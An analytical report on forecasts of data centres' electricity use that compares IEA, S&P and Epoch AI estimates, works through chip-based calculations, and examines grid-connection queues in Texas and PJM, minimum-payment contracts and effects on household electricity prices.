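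Dates can have the same effect. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment, chips and grid connections have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but that consumption after 2030 could exceed its earlier projections. An executive with 2035 in mind could answer "higher" and be close to the IEA's own view. Old forecasts can also affect the answer. S&P Global, writing about the IEA's 2025 report, also mentioned an estimate of 1,000 TWh by 2026 from Energy Intelligence, a London think-tank. Anyone who still had that number in mind should have answered "lower", because the forecast IANS reported for 2026 is 565 TWh.

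Respondents may also have heard that demand had already exceeded the forecasts. S&P's March report has a section headed "Power demand for data centers exceeds all projections", and an executive who had read only that heading would have had a reason to answer "higher". The IEA, however, found that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections.

The safest way to compare forecasts of data centres' electricity use is as multiples of 2025 use, because differences in the starting figures then cancel out. In the IEA's central projection, use in 2030 is 1.96 times its 2025 level. In S&P's scenario it is 1.80 times the 2025 level of 860 TWh, and the top of S&P's range is 2.1 times. An executive who expects use to reach two and a half times its 2025 level is therefore above all of these projections, while one who expects it to double is only slightly above the IEA's.

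### Did the IEA raise its forecast after the survey?

The *World Energy Outlook* appeared four weeks after the ADIPEC results, with a figure for 2030 about 50 TWh (5%) above the IEA's previous one. The increase may have any of three causes, so it doesn't necessarily show that the executives were right.

Rounding could account for some or all of the change. The new figure is "roughly" 1,000 TWh. If the IEA or the journalists rounded to the nearest hundred, the underlying number could be anywhere from 950 to 1,050 TWh, and the true change could be anywhere from zero to 100 TWh.

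The change of scenario could matter too. The 950 TWh is a central projection for data centres, while the 1,000 TWh belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes firm government plans that aren't yet in force. Columbia Business School lists tax breaks and federal grants in the United States and fast approvals in China among the policies that drive data centre construction. If a few governments had firm plans to speed up approvals, a scenario that includes those plans could have higher consumption than one that doesn't.

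Or the IEA may have revised its forecast after seeing several more months of orders and construction. Evans reports that the *Outlook*'s main scenarios changed little from the previous year's, but that doesn't rule out a revision of fifty terawatt-hours. That is about 0.15% of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030, too little to show up in a summary of the whole energy system.

Two comparisons would distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the unrounded 2030 figure with the 2025 edition's figure for the same scenario would show how far the IEA had revised its view. Comparing the Current Policies and Stated Policies figures within the 2026 edition would show how much government plans affect the projection. If those two figures were nearly identical, the difference between the scenarios could explain little of the rise.

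Until someone makes those comparisons, the most likely explanation seems to be a small revision obscured by rounding. According to the IEA, the limits on data centres before 2030 are mostly equipment, chips, grid connections and finance, and government plans not yet in force can't do much about those in four years.

Even a genuine revision would show only that one forecaster now agrees a little more with the executives, not that data centres had used more electricity than expected. A 5% increase fits the answer "higher", but it doesn't support the 32% who expect demand to be much higher.

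## Estimating electricity use from chips and servers

Much of the gap between S&P's and the IEA's totals seems to come from how each turns equipment into terawatt-hours. The IEA has published its method, which starts from the computers inside data centres and works out how much electricity they need. A simplified version for AI chips fits on one line:

electricity per year = chips installed × power per chip × average use × PUE × 8,760 hours

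- **Chips installed** are the AI chips that are plugged in and working. Chips waiting in a warehouse don't count, and neither do retired ones.
- **Power per chip** is the most a chip can draw, plus its share of everything else in the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches.
- **Average use** is the equipment's own load factor, measured against that maximum.
- **PUE** and the **8,760 hours** in a year work as they did in the earlier sums for whole sites, except that a chip that starts work in July counts for only half the hours.

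Average use is higher than the share of its capacity a server is using, because an idle server still draws power. Spencer and Singh, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's 2026 report, give the formula for a server:

average draw = (maximum draw − idle draw) × utilisation + idle draw

Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts (kW) at most and 3 kW when idle. At 60% utilisation, it would draw (10 − 3) × 0.6 + 3 = 7.2 kW, or 72% of its maximum.

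### A worked example with Nvidia's Blackwell chips

Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up most of its AI sales in 2025. According to Spencer and Singh, each chip is rated at 1 kW, and a rack of 72 chips needs 130 kW. The chips account for 72 kW of that and the rack's other equipment for 58 kW. The rack needs about 1.8 kW per chip, so a calculation that used only the chip's rating would miss almost half of the rack's power.

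Nvidia doesn't regularly publish the number of chips it sells. In the *Methodology* for its chip sales data, the research group Epoch AI estimates this number by dividing Nvidia's revenue from AI computing by the likely price of each type of chip. The result is 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by the end of October 2025. If Epoch's prices were 10% too high, its count would be about 9% too low. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given a figure of 3 million, excluding China.

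For average use, a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, offers some guidance. Spencer and Singh report that the hyperscale sites EPRI examined, the huge data centres of the big technology companies, drew 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average. Smaller colocation sites, which rent space to other companies, drew 57%. A value of 65% is roughly in the middle. With a PUE of 1.2, the sum is

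2.54 million × 1.8 kW × 0.65 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = about 31 TWh a year.

That is 6% of what all data centres used in 2025. It is the annual rate once every chip is running. The chips used less than this in 2025 because many of them arrived partway through the year.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Electricity per year | Change from 31 TWh |
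|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average use | 65% | 48% to 80% | 23 to 38 TWh | −26% to +23% |
| Chips installed | 2.54 million | 1.9 to 3.0 million | 23 to 37 TWh | −25% to +18% |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 28 to 37 TWh | −9% to +20% |
| Power per chip | 1.8 kW | 1.74 to 2.05 kW | 30 to 36 TWh | −3% to +14% |

The low value for average use is the IEA's world average, and the high value is the 80% assumed in the rule of thumb of 7 TWh per gigawatt. The low chip count assumes that a quarter of the chips were not yet running, and the high count is Huang's figure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database gives both ends of the PUE range. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. The range for power per chip comes from Epoch's allowances for servers and networking.

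Average use affects the total most, followed closely by the number of chips. For chips whose makers disclose less than Nvidia does, the number of chips is the larger uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction. Applying that margin to the Blackwell count would give a total of 21 to 47 TWh and make the number of chips the largest uncertainty there too.

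Errors can also add up. The chips' estimated electricity use ranges from 15 TWh a year with all four inputs at their lowest values to 62 TWh with all four at their highest. Such extremes are unlikely, but two careful analysts' estimates could easily differ by half.

### The IEA's extra 465 TWh

The same formula can run backwards, from a forecast to the equipment it requires. The IEA's projected rise from 485 to 950 TWh is an increase of 465 TWh. The capacity needed to use that much is

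465 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.80) = 66 GW at an 80% load factor, or

465 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.60) = 88 GW at 60%.

The difference of 22 GW is equivalent to 22 of the giant campuses that make headlines.

The IEA's own tables have data centres adding much more capacity than either sum suggests:

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, including cooling | 114 GW | 226 GW |
| Installed capacity, computers only | 82 GW | 174 GW |
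| Average use of capacity | 48% | 48% |
| PUE | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Electricity use | 485 TWh | 945 TWh |

The added equipment has a capacity of 112 GW and runs at a little under half of that. (The tables give 945 TWh for 2030, which the report's summary rounds to 950.) The percentage is low partly because the IEA divides by the rated capacity of the installed equipment, and servers rarely draw their full rated power. EPRI divides by the capacity of the grid connection. A group of sites could contain equipment rated at 112 GW and never draw more than 66 GW from the grid, in which case both 48% and 80% would be correct.

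Mixing the two definitions causes large errors. Multiplying the IEA's 226 GW by 80% and the hours in a year gives 1,584 TWh for 2030, almost exactly the 1,587 TWh that S&P's 451 Research projects. The match could be a coincidence, because the same calculation for 2025 gives 799 TWh, against 451 Research's 860 TWh. Still, the match adds some support to the view that the two forecasters disagree mainly about how heavily the equipment is used.

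Each percentage point increase in the average share of capacity in use adds about 20 TWh to the 2030 total. If data centres ran at 53% of capacity instead of 48%, they would use roughly 1,045 TWh, and the executives who answered "higher" would be right even with no extra sites.

The falling PUE, by contrast, lowers the projection. If PUE stayed at 1.38, the computers the IEA expects in 2030 would need 1,010 TWh, 65 TWh more than it projects. The forecast therefore depends on new buildings being much more efficient than old ones. This assumption seems reasonable because the IEA expects most of the gains to come at less efficient sites, and only slight improvement at hyperscale sites, which are already at 1.13.

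### How the IEA's model works

The IEA's model follows an approach that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades. It covers all data-centre computers, including those that do no AI work, and proceeds in four steps:

1. It estimates how many servers are in place from annual shipments and the number of years each server lasts. Shipment figures come mainly from IDC, a market research firm, and the IEA compares them with data from other firms. It estimates storage and network equipment separately.
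2. It divides the equipment among regions and among three kinds of site: hyperscale, colocation and enterprise, the last being data centres that organisations run for themselves.
3. It calculates each group's average power draw, using the server formula above.
4. It multiplies the result by a PUE that depends on the kind of site and the local climate, then adds everything up.

Servers matter most in these estimates because they use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage uses about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient hyperscale site to more than 30% at an inefficient enterprise one. In the 2025 projection, servers with AI chips accounted for almost half of the growth to 2030, so a calculation based only on those servers would leave out more than half of the increase.

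In its 2026 projection, the IEA assumes that annual shipments of AI chips will be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, which means growth of 17% a year. The market research firm TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise by more than 28% in 2026, according to the trade site EMSNow. If chip shipments also grew at that rate in 2026, they could reach the IEA's 2030 figure by growing less than 15% a year afterwards. The IEA's assumption therefore doesn't look too high, though supply shortages could interrupt the growth.

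The model needs data that companies mostly keep to themselves. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) described the historical data as "quite patchy and uncertain" and identified equipment stocks and operating data as the main gaps. Published estimates differ by a factor of 40 in some cases, according to the IEA's *Understanding data centre electricity use in the AI era*. Kamiya and Coroamă's *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025) critically reviews more than 100 studies and projections.

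### Retired chips and actual power draw

Nobody publishes how many AI chips owners retire each year. Epoch puts their typical life at three to six years, and the IEA takes its server lifetimes from US estimates. The IEA's totals are too high if owners scrap servers sooner than it assumes, and too low if they keep old servers running longer because new ones are scarce.

The size of this error depends on how fast shipments grow. When shipments double every year, most of the chips in use are new, so if chips last six years instead of four, the number installed is only 5% higher. When shipments grow 17% a year, it is 31% higher. The effect on electricity would be smaller because older chips draw less power each. Still, the IEA's assumption about lifetimes will matter more in 2030 than it did in 2025. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, so its running total is slightly too high.

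Actual power draw is harder to estimate. Estimates that assume every chip normally draws its rated power are too high, sometimes by half or more. The IEA doesn't assume this, but it bases idle power and utilisation on American estimates and published research. Its figure for average use stays at 48% through 2030, even as AI servers make up a growing share of the equipment. If companies use those expensive servers more heavily than other servers, the projection is too low.

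EPRI's 75% figure for hyperscale sites gives some reason to suspect this, since the IEA's figure is 52% of installed capacity. The different definitions could explain the gap, and only meter readings alongside an equipment inventory would settle it. Spencer and Singh note that some AI sites also run useless calculations to smooth out sudden swings in power. A model based on useful work would miss the extra electricity this uses.

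### Sites in China

China accounts for about a quarter of the IEA's total for 2025 and more than a third of its projected growth, with electricity use by the country's data centres rising from 117 TWh to 277 TWh. The IEA estimates China's share largely from IDC's regional breakdown of the market and assumes that servers there have the same operating characteristics as American ones.

Estimates of China's own AI chip production vary widely. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects figures for Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000, while the chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The lower figure may cover only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain.

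The effect on electricity use is smaller than the fourfold gap suggests. If each of the 605,000 disputed chips drew as much power as a Blackwell chip, with the same average use and PUE, they would use about 7 TWh a year, or 6% of China's total. Leaving them out would make the estimate too low. However, Chinese officials have warned about overbuilding, and empty or half-used data centres would make the estimate too high. The net effect is unclear, and an error in how much China's data centres are used could easily be larger than an error in counting Huawei's chips.

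### Power plants at the data centre

Onsite generation is less of a problem for the equipment method than for other methods. A chip uses the same amount of electricity whether the power comes from the grid or from a gas turbine next door, so the IEA's total should include both. Grid statistics may leave out onsite generation. If they do, a researcher who compared the IEA's estimate with them could wrongly conclude that the estimate was too high, and a forecast based on grid data would start too low.

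Until recently, data centres got little power from onsite gas plants. Spencer and Singh describe the largest such project, in Tennessee, which began with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them down once it had a grid connection. They expect 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

That capacity would supply less electricity than its size suggests, because a site that relies on its own turbines needs spares. According to Spencer and Singh, a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. If the 15 to 27 GW includes the spares and the data centres run at a 70% load factor, the turbines would supply roughly 55 to 125 TWh a year. Grid statistics could therefore miss 6% to 13% of the IEA's total for 2030.

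The IEA projects that data centres will use 945 TWh in 2030, and that power plants will have to generate just over 1,000 TWh to supply them because of grid losses. The "roughly 1,000 TWh" that newspapers took from the November *World Energy Outlook* might also measure generation rather than use, which would be a further reason to doubt that the IEA had raised its forecast.

### Checks from satellites and permits

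Epoch buys satellite images of large data centres and counts the cooling units, because the heat a site can remove limits the power its computers can use. It then compares the result with building permits, the size of backup generators and companies' statements. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's estimate of the capacity of seven cooling towers almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

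The results are usually rougher. At the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Epoch thinks 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 1 GW, the true figure is usually between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch at first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, but rejected that figure as unrealistic for the building's size.

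Other trackers reach different results. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, noted that Epoch listed Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

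Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. That range is too wide to scale the known sites up to a reliable world total. Coverage is also better in the United States, where Epoch finds more permits online, so the database does little to fill the gap in China. In its own satellite analysis, the IEA estimated that 21 large American AI sites have a combined capacity of more than 6 GW. Both projects are good evidence that companies are really building, but they can't show how much electricity a finished building uses in a year.

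Chip sales offer a broader check. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. At the IEA's average use of 48%, that would be 126 TWh a year, and at 65% it would be 171 TWh. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies a 2025 figure of no more than 155 TWh. (The ceiling of 210 TWh calculated earlier from growth rates was therefore generous.)

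The two estimates are reasonably consistent, though they don't measure exactly the same thing. Many of the chips ran for only part of 2025, and AI-focused sites also contain other computers. Epoch's 30 GW estimate multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5, but Epoch's chip sales page suggests that a site draws roughly twice the rated power, which would lower the estimate to 24 GW.

Some of these checks also share evidence. You et al. based their estimate of Amazon's total stock of Trainium2 chips partly on two campuses with about 1.3 million of them. Epoch had measured those campuses using satellite images and company statements. Comparing the estimate with those images would therefore do little to confirm it.

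### What companies report

Electricity bills would be the best check, and technology companies' annual reports are the closest substitute. Spencer and Singh put the combined use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, only about a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity. The IEA inferred Amazon's figure from the company's water use.

The four companies' electricity use grew by 20% in 2024, close to the 19% growth the IEA estimates for hyperscale and colocation sites combined, from 260 to 310 TWh. The IEA's estimate for hyperscale sites alone grew by only 12%, from 148 to 166 TWh, which makes its model look too low. But big technology companies also rent space in colocation sites, so the combined estimate is the fairer comparison if their reported totals include some of that electricity.

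Spencer and Singh had no company figures for 2025 when they wrote. In the IEA's model, the combined electricity use of hyperscale and colocation sites rose by another 19% that year, to 370 TWh. If the four companies' use rose much faster than that, the model may underestimate how many servers they installed or how hard they ran them.

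## Estimating demand from requests for grid connections

Utilities have to order transformers and plan power lines years before a data centre opens, so they start from connection requests, in which developers state how much power they want, where, and from what date. A worldwide count of chips can't show which substation will need the power. Planners list the requests and then discount them, because developers will abandon some projects and finish others late, and the rest will often draw less power than requested.

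Forecasts based on requests for grid connections are usually of peak demand, the gigawatts that customers draw in the busiest hour of the year, because the grid has to be able to carry that much. Many people in the energy industry see these forecasts in their jobs, and some of the forecasts are far higher than the IEA's projections would support.

### From a request to a forecast

In its simplest form the calculation is

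expected peak = requested power × realisation rate × share of contracted power drawn

The realisation rate covers the projects that go ahead and start taking electricity. The last term is the most those projects draw at any moment, as a share of the power they contracted for. Here is the formula applied to an imaginary queue of 10 GW:

| Assumptions | Realisation rate | Share drawn | Expected peak | Electricity per year |
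|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 50% | 1.5 GW | 11 TWh |
| Texas discounts from 2025 | 55.4% | 49.8% | 2.8 GW | 19 TWh |
| Generous | 80% | 80% | 6.4 GW | 45 TWh |
| No discount | 100% | 100% | 10 GW | 70 TWh |

The last column assumes that the sites draw 80% of their own peak on average. The cautious and generous values are invented, but a planner could defend either set, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

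The second row uses real discounts from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) explains how it derived them from recent projects. Large projects due to start between 2022 and 2024 were 180 days late on average. Data centres due in those years had peaked at an average of 49.8% of the power they requested. Some projects due in 2024 had no signed agreement, only a letter in which an officer of the local utility vouched for them. The 55.4% is the share of these projects that had begun taking power.

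ERCOT applied the delay to all the large projects that utilities reported. It applied the 49.8% to data centres other than cryptocurrency mines, and the 55.4% only to projects with letters. A data centre with a signed contract and a financial commitment therefore counted for about half of its request, while one with a letter was subject to both percentages and counted for 28%.

The 55.4% is a share of projects, but the formula needs a share of gigawatts. If small projects go ahead more often than large ones, the share of gigawatts is lower. The 49.8% may be too low, because some of these sites were barely a year old when ERCOT looked at them and were probably still filling up. The hyperscale sites in the EPRI study drew 75% of their connected capacity on average, so their peaks must have been higher. Replacing 49.8% with 70% would raise the expected peak in the second row to 3.9 GW.

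The delay matters less for a long-range forecast, because a data centre due in 2027 will have caught up long before 2030.

### Cheap requests and duplicates

Cobler (2026) reported in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* that a developer in Texas needed only to submit an information form to join the queue, and that speculators had done so. A site with a claim to a large supply of power is worth more than one without, so someone with an option on some farmland can file a request, look for a tenant afterwards, and lose very little if none appears.

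Serious developers also have reasons to ask for too much power. A company that may want to expand would rather reserve 1 GW now than ask for another 500 MW later and have to join the back of the queue. A company that wants one campus may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get power first.

Duplicate requests are hard to remove because each utility sees only its own applications. Suppose a developer wants to build a single 1 GW campus and applies in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. Even if each utility assumes only a 50% chance that the project will go ahead, and so counts 0.5 GW, the three forecasts add up to 1.5 GW for a 1 GW campus.

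A realisation rate based on past projects allows for duplicates, because applications that a developer dropped in favour of another state count as failures. But it reflects only how often developers filed duplicates in the past. If they used to apply in two places and now apply in five, last year's rate will be far too high.

Forecasters can also count the same demand twice. Grid operators predict ordinary growth from employment and industrial output, and a boom in data centres raises both. PJM (2026), the grid operator for a large area of the eastern United States, reviewed the economic data in its model to reduce this double counting.

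### Texas: a forecast its own publisher doubted

ERCOT's queue of large projects grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT's chief executive told a Texas Senate committee that the queue had reached about 474 GW by June 2026, with roughly 90% of it for data centres (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). Data-centre projects in one state had therefore requested about 427 GW, while the IEA expects 226 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide in 2030.

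Much of this went into an official forecast, although nobody expects Texas to build all of it. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives preliminary peaks of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, based on data from local utilities. For comparison, the highest demand in May 2026 was 77.8 GW, slightly less than in May 2025.

ERCOT's rules required it to publish the forecast, but its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in the announcement that future growth would probably be lower. ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in a later newsletter that few people in the industry found 368 GW credible for market planning. An executive who had this forecast in mind when Kekst CNC called for the survey should have answered "lower".

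ERCOT offered the state's Public Utility Commission two ways to lower the number. One was a realisation rate, described in ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026). Staff took the computing projects that utilities had reported in 2025 with start dates up to 1 March 2026, and used grid data, satellite images and queue records to check which had started.

The other option, which ERCOT preferred and the commission chose on 18 June, relies on a new procedure called Batch Zero. ERCOT sorts all projects of 75 MW or more by how far they have advanced and studies the eligible ones together rather than one by one. The most advanced, which ERCOT calls "base load", receive all the power they asked for. Others receive an allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032, depending on what the grid can reliably supply. The rest must wait for a later batch. The adjusted forecast counts only the base load.

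Vegas gave a House committee the preliminary results as of 28 July:

| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Power requested | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 0.43 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 0.51 GW |
| Eligible for a yearly allocation | 127 | 114 GW | 0.90 GW |
| Excluded: no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 GW | 0.43 GW |
| Excluded: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 0.87 GW |

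More than half of the requested power belonged to projects without a qualifying study. They were also about twice as big, on average, as the base-load projects, which is a good reason to distrust a realisation rate based on the number of projects instead of gigawatts.

In June, ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW of projects to qualify, but seven weeks later about 205 GW looked eligible. Either more of the projects are serious than ERCOT believed, or developers found the requirements easier to meet than it expected. ERCOT planned to ask a sample of developers for evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the companies that will use the buildings.

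Even the base-load figure could overstate actual use, because it includes these projects at their full requested power. If they peaked at 49.8% of that power, as the earlier data centres did, 65 GW would become 32 GW. The base-load figure could also be too low by 2032, because it leaves out every project that will receive a yearly allocation, and some of those will surely go ahead.

In April 2026, ERCOT counted 5.9 GW of large projects operating in Texas, against 445.8 GW of requests for power by 2033. The 5.9 GW is the sum of the highest demand each site has ever reached, and the sites draw less in a typical month. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), sites with permission to draw 9.0 GW had a combined monthly peak of 3.9 GW, or 43% of the permitted amount. (The slides date this reading to March 2025, apparently a misprint for 2026.) Some of the permitted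 sites had not started operating, so the 43% combines the last two terms of the formula.

ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for classifying Batch Zero projects because of a moratorium by the governor, Greg Abbott, Utility Dive reported. It issued conditional classifications on 3 September. A report on an audit of the requests is due on 10 December 2026. According to ERCOT, the rules will tighten again after this year, and forecasts will include large projects only if they have a signed connection agreement.

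The discounts from 2025 show how much these choices affect the estimates. Texas utilities reported a total demand of 208 GW for 2030, including ordinary customers, which ERCOT adjusted down to 138 GW. According to Utility Dive, the consultancy Ascend estimated 120 GW by assuming further delays and applying the 55.4% success rate to proposed projects. Both lower figures are still well above Texas's record demand.

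### PJM: lower for 2028, higher for 2036

PJM coordinates the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area that includes the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia. According to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025), PJM asks utilities in July which large projects they expect, receives their answers in September, vets them during the autumn and publishes a forecast in January.

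For its January 2026 forecast, PJM separated "firm" projects, which have a service or construction commitment, from the others. Only firm projects can affect the auction in which PJM pays power plants to be available. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) explains that PJM discounted the less certain requests. PJM also assumed that a data centre takes at least 36 months to reach full demand, and that full demand is 70% of its final capacity unless the utility can support a different figure. A 1 GW campus would count for 700 MW after three years and, if its demand grew steadily, would average about 117 MW in its first year.

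Stricter vetting helped lower the forecast for the next few years. Power Magazine reported that the summer peak forecast fell from the previous year's by 2.6 GW for 2026, 4.4 GW for 2028 and 1.6 GW for 2031. Data centres were only part of the reason. Large projects account for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.6% cut for summer 2026, and most of the rest comes from changes such as a weaker economic forecast, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026).

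Utility Dive reported that PJM has raised its longer-term forecast for growth in summer peak demand from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, and now expects the peak to reach about 222 GW in 2036. That is nearly 66 GW more than today's peak of about 156 GW.

PJM's record suggests that forecasts based on requests don't always come out too high. PJM decided to publish a check on its data-centre figures every May because so many people asked how reliable they were (Boyd (2026), in *Load Adjustment Accuracy Report*). In the first check, PJM (2026) compared its forecast of large-project demand for July 2025 with what utilities measured. The figures for individual zones add up to a forecast of 7.7 GW and a measured peak of 8.2 GW, about 6% higher than forecast.

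The actual forecast error was a little larger, because several zones had a forecast but no measurements. In the four zones with both, demand was 8% above the forecast. Dominion's zone, which covers most of Virginia's data centres, used 5.6 GW, compared with PJM's forecast of 5.0 GW. Demand in the zones of American Electric Power and New Jersey's PSE&G was slightly below forecast.

This partly supports the executives. PJM had published the forecast only six months earlier, when most of the buildings that would be running in July already existed, whereas a 2036 forecast depends on projects that may so far have only a plot of land and a connection request. PJM's timetable also gives the executives some support, because the forecast that was current during Kekst CNC's polling in autumn 2026 used information that utilities had submitted a year earlier.

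### Adding up the utilities' forecasts

A single utility can't tell whether its customers' plans are realistic for the country as a whole. Two consultancies have tested this by adding up utilities' forecasts and comparing the total with something the utilities don't control.

In a 2025 report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, London Economics International checked American grid planners' forecasts against the supply of AI chips. It estimated that the growth in data centres the planners expected up to 2030 would need about 90% of the world's additional AI chips, although the United States accounts for less than half of global demand for them. The law centre campaigns against new gas plants and so had an interest in this result, but the argument is sound because a data centre without chips uses hardly any electricity.

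Grid Strategies has the opposite interest, since it generally argues for building more transmission lines, but it reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It found that utilities' forecasts included about 90 GW of data-centre growth by 2030, whereas analysts who follow the data-centre market expected about 65 GW, which would make the utilities' forecasts about 25 GW too high.

The IEA projects that the world's data centres will add 112 GW of capacity between 2025 and 2030. An additional 90 GW in the United States would be 80% of that increase, although the country accounts for about 45% of data-centre electricity use. Even the analysts' 65 GW looks high against the IEA's projection, but the definitions of capacity differ.

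Adding up utilities' forecasts can overstate national demand even if most of the individual forecasts are reasonable. A utility in Virginia and one in Texas may each be right to prepare for 5 GW if either could plausibly win the same projects, but the total would count those projects twice.

### What a wrong forecast costs

If planners expect too little demand, data centres arrive before the power plants and lines they need. New customers wait for a connection, or everyone competes for the same supply and pays more for it. In the worst case, the operator has too little power in reserve to get through a heatwave. PJM already expects to be about 2.6 GW short of its target reserve for 2027. The expected shortfall was about 6.6 GW before PJM changed its assumptions about future customers, which lowered that year's demand forecast by about 4 GW.

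Too high a forecast also costs money, and in PJM's area customers can start paying before construction begins. PJM buys enough capacity at auction to meet the forecast, so a higher forecast raises the price that power plants receive for being available. Customers pay that price even if the data centres never open, so it matters that PJM now lets only firm projects into the auction.

Elsewhere, the cost comes from power plants and lines that nobody needs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh a year, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then spends an extra $150 million a year on equipment for a data centre that is expected to use 2 TWh a year.

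| What the data centre does | Total sales | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 2 TWh, as forecast | 12 TWh | 9.6 cents |
| Uses half as much | 11 TWh | 10.5 cents |
| Never opens | 10 TWh | 11.5 cents |

If the forecast is right, everyone's price falls by 4% because the new customer takes on part of the existing costs. If the data centre never opens, the other customers pay 15% more to cover the cost of equipment they don't use.

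In Texas, investors rather than customers carry most of the risk of building an unneeded power plant, though customers still pay for the power lines. Exaggerated forecasts can still do harm there, because investors who have repeatedly seen predicted shortages fail to appear may not finance a plant when the next prediction is right. Ascend argues that forward markets, where people trade electricity for later delivery, have persistently differed from actual outcomes, and that this has already weakened the signals investors rely on.

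### Minimum-payment contracts

Utilities can shift some of this risk to the developer with a minimum-payment contract. The developer pays for a fixed share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.

The best-known example is in Ohio, where the state's regulator approved special terms in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power whose territory includes the data centres around Columbus. New data centres of more than 25 MW must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they say they need. This includes up to four years in which they build up their demand. They also have to show that they can afford it, and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

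A developer who reserves 1,000 MW and draws 500 MW therefore pays for 850 MW. In the example above, a data centre using its full 2 TWh would contribute about $192 million a year. With an 85% minimum, it would owe $163 million even if it used no electricity, enough to cover the $150 million of new equipment. This protection is limited because power lines last for decades, much longer than 12 years, and a contract is worth little if the company behind it goes bankrupt.

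Minimum payments also make connection requests more informative, because exaggerated requests now cost money. AEP Ohio's data-centre requests fell from more than 30 GW before the new terms to about 13 GW afterwards.

Some of the other 17 GW was probably imaginary, but developers may have taken some real projects to states with easier terms, where those projects would appear in another utility's queue. The queue could also shrink by more than half without changing how much electricity Ohio's data centres are expected to use. If AEP Ohio had always expected 6.5 GW to go ahead, its realisation rate rose from 22% to 50% when the queue shrank. A forecaster who kept using 22% on the shorter queue would then predict 2.8 GW, which is far too low.

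The same problem will soon arise in Texas. Developers whose projects ERCOT moves out of the base-load category must raise their financial security to $50,000 per megawatt to stay in Batch Zero. For a 1 GW campus that is $50 million, enough to deter a developer with only an option on land, but not a large technology company. Unlike Ohio's rule, the deposit doesn't commit developers to years of payments. But if it works, the remaining projects will be more likely to be built than those of 2022 to 2024, and the old discounts will be too large for them.

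### The MIT estimate of household prices

The 2.1% rise in US household electricity prices mentioned earlier is an estimate by Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*. They linked the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to the prices, investments and regulatory decisions of the utilities concerned, and estimated how much the data centres had changed prices. The average price for all customers rose by 2.7%, so prices presumably rose more for businesses than for households.

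The 2.1% is the effect of data centres arriving, not an annual price rise. It would add about $3 to a monthly bill of $150. The figure applies better to households whose utility gained data centres than to the average American household.

Price increases also varied widely around the average. Prices rose by 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, which earn a regulated profit on what they build. The effect was also larger in states that have opened their electricity markets to competition. Meeks and colleagues found that utilities invested more after data centres arrived, and that regulators increased the value of the assets on which the companies may earn a return. Customers pay for both through their rates. Prices rose less where the new demand made better use of the system, as the calculations above would suggest.

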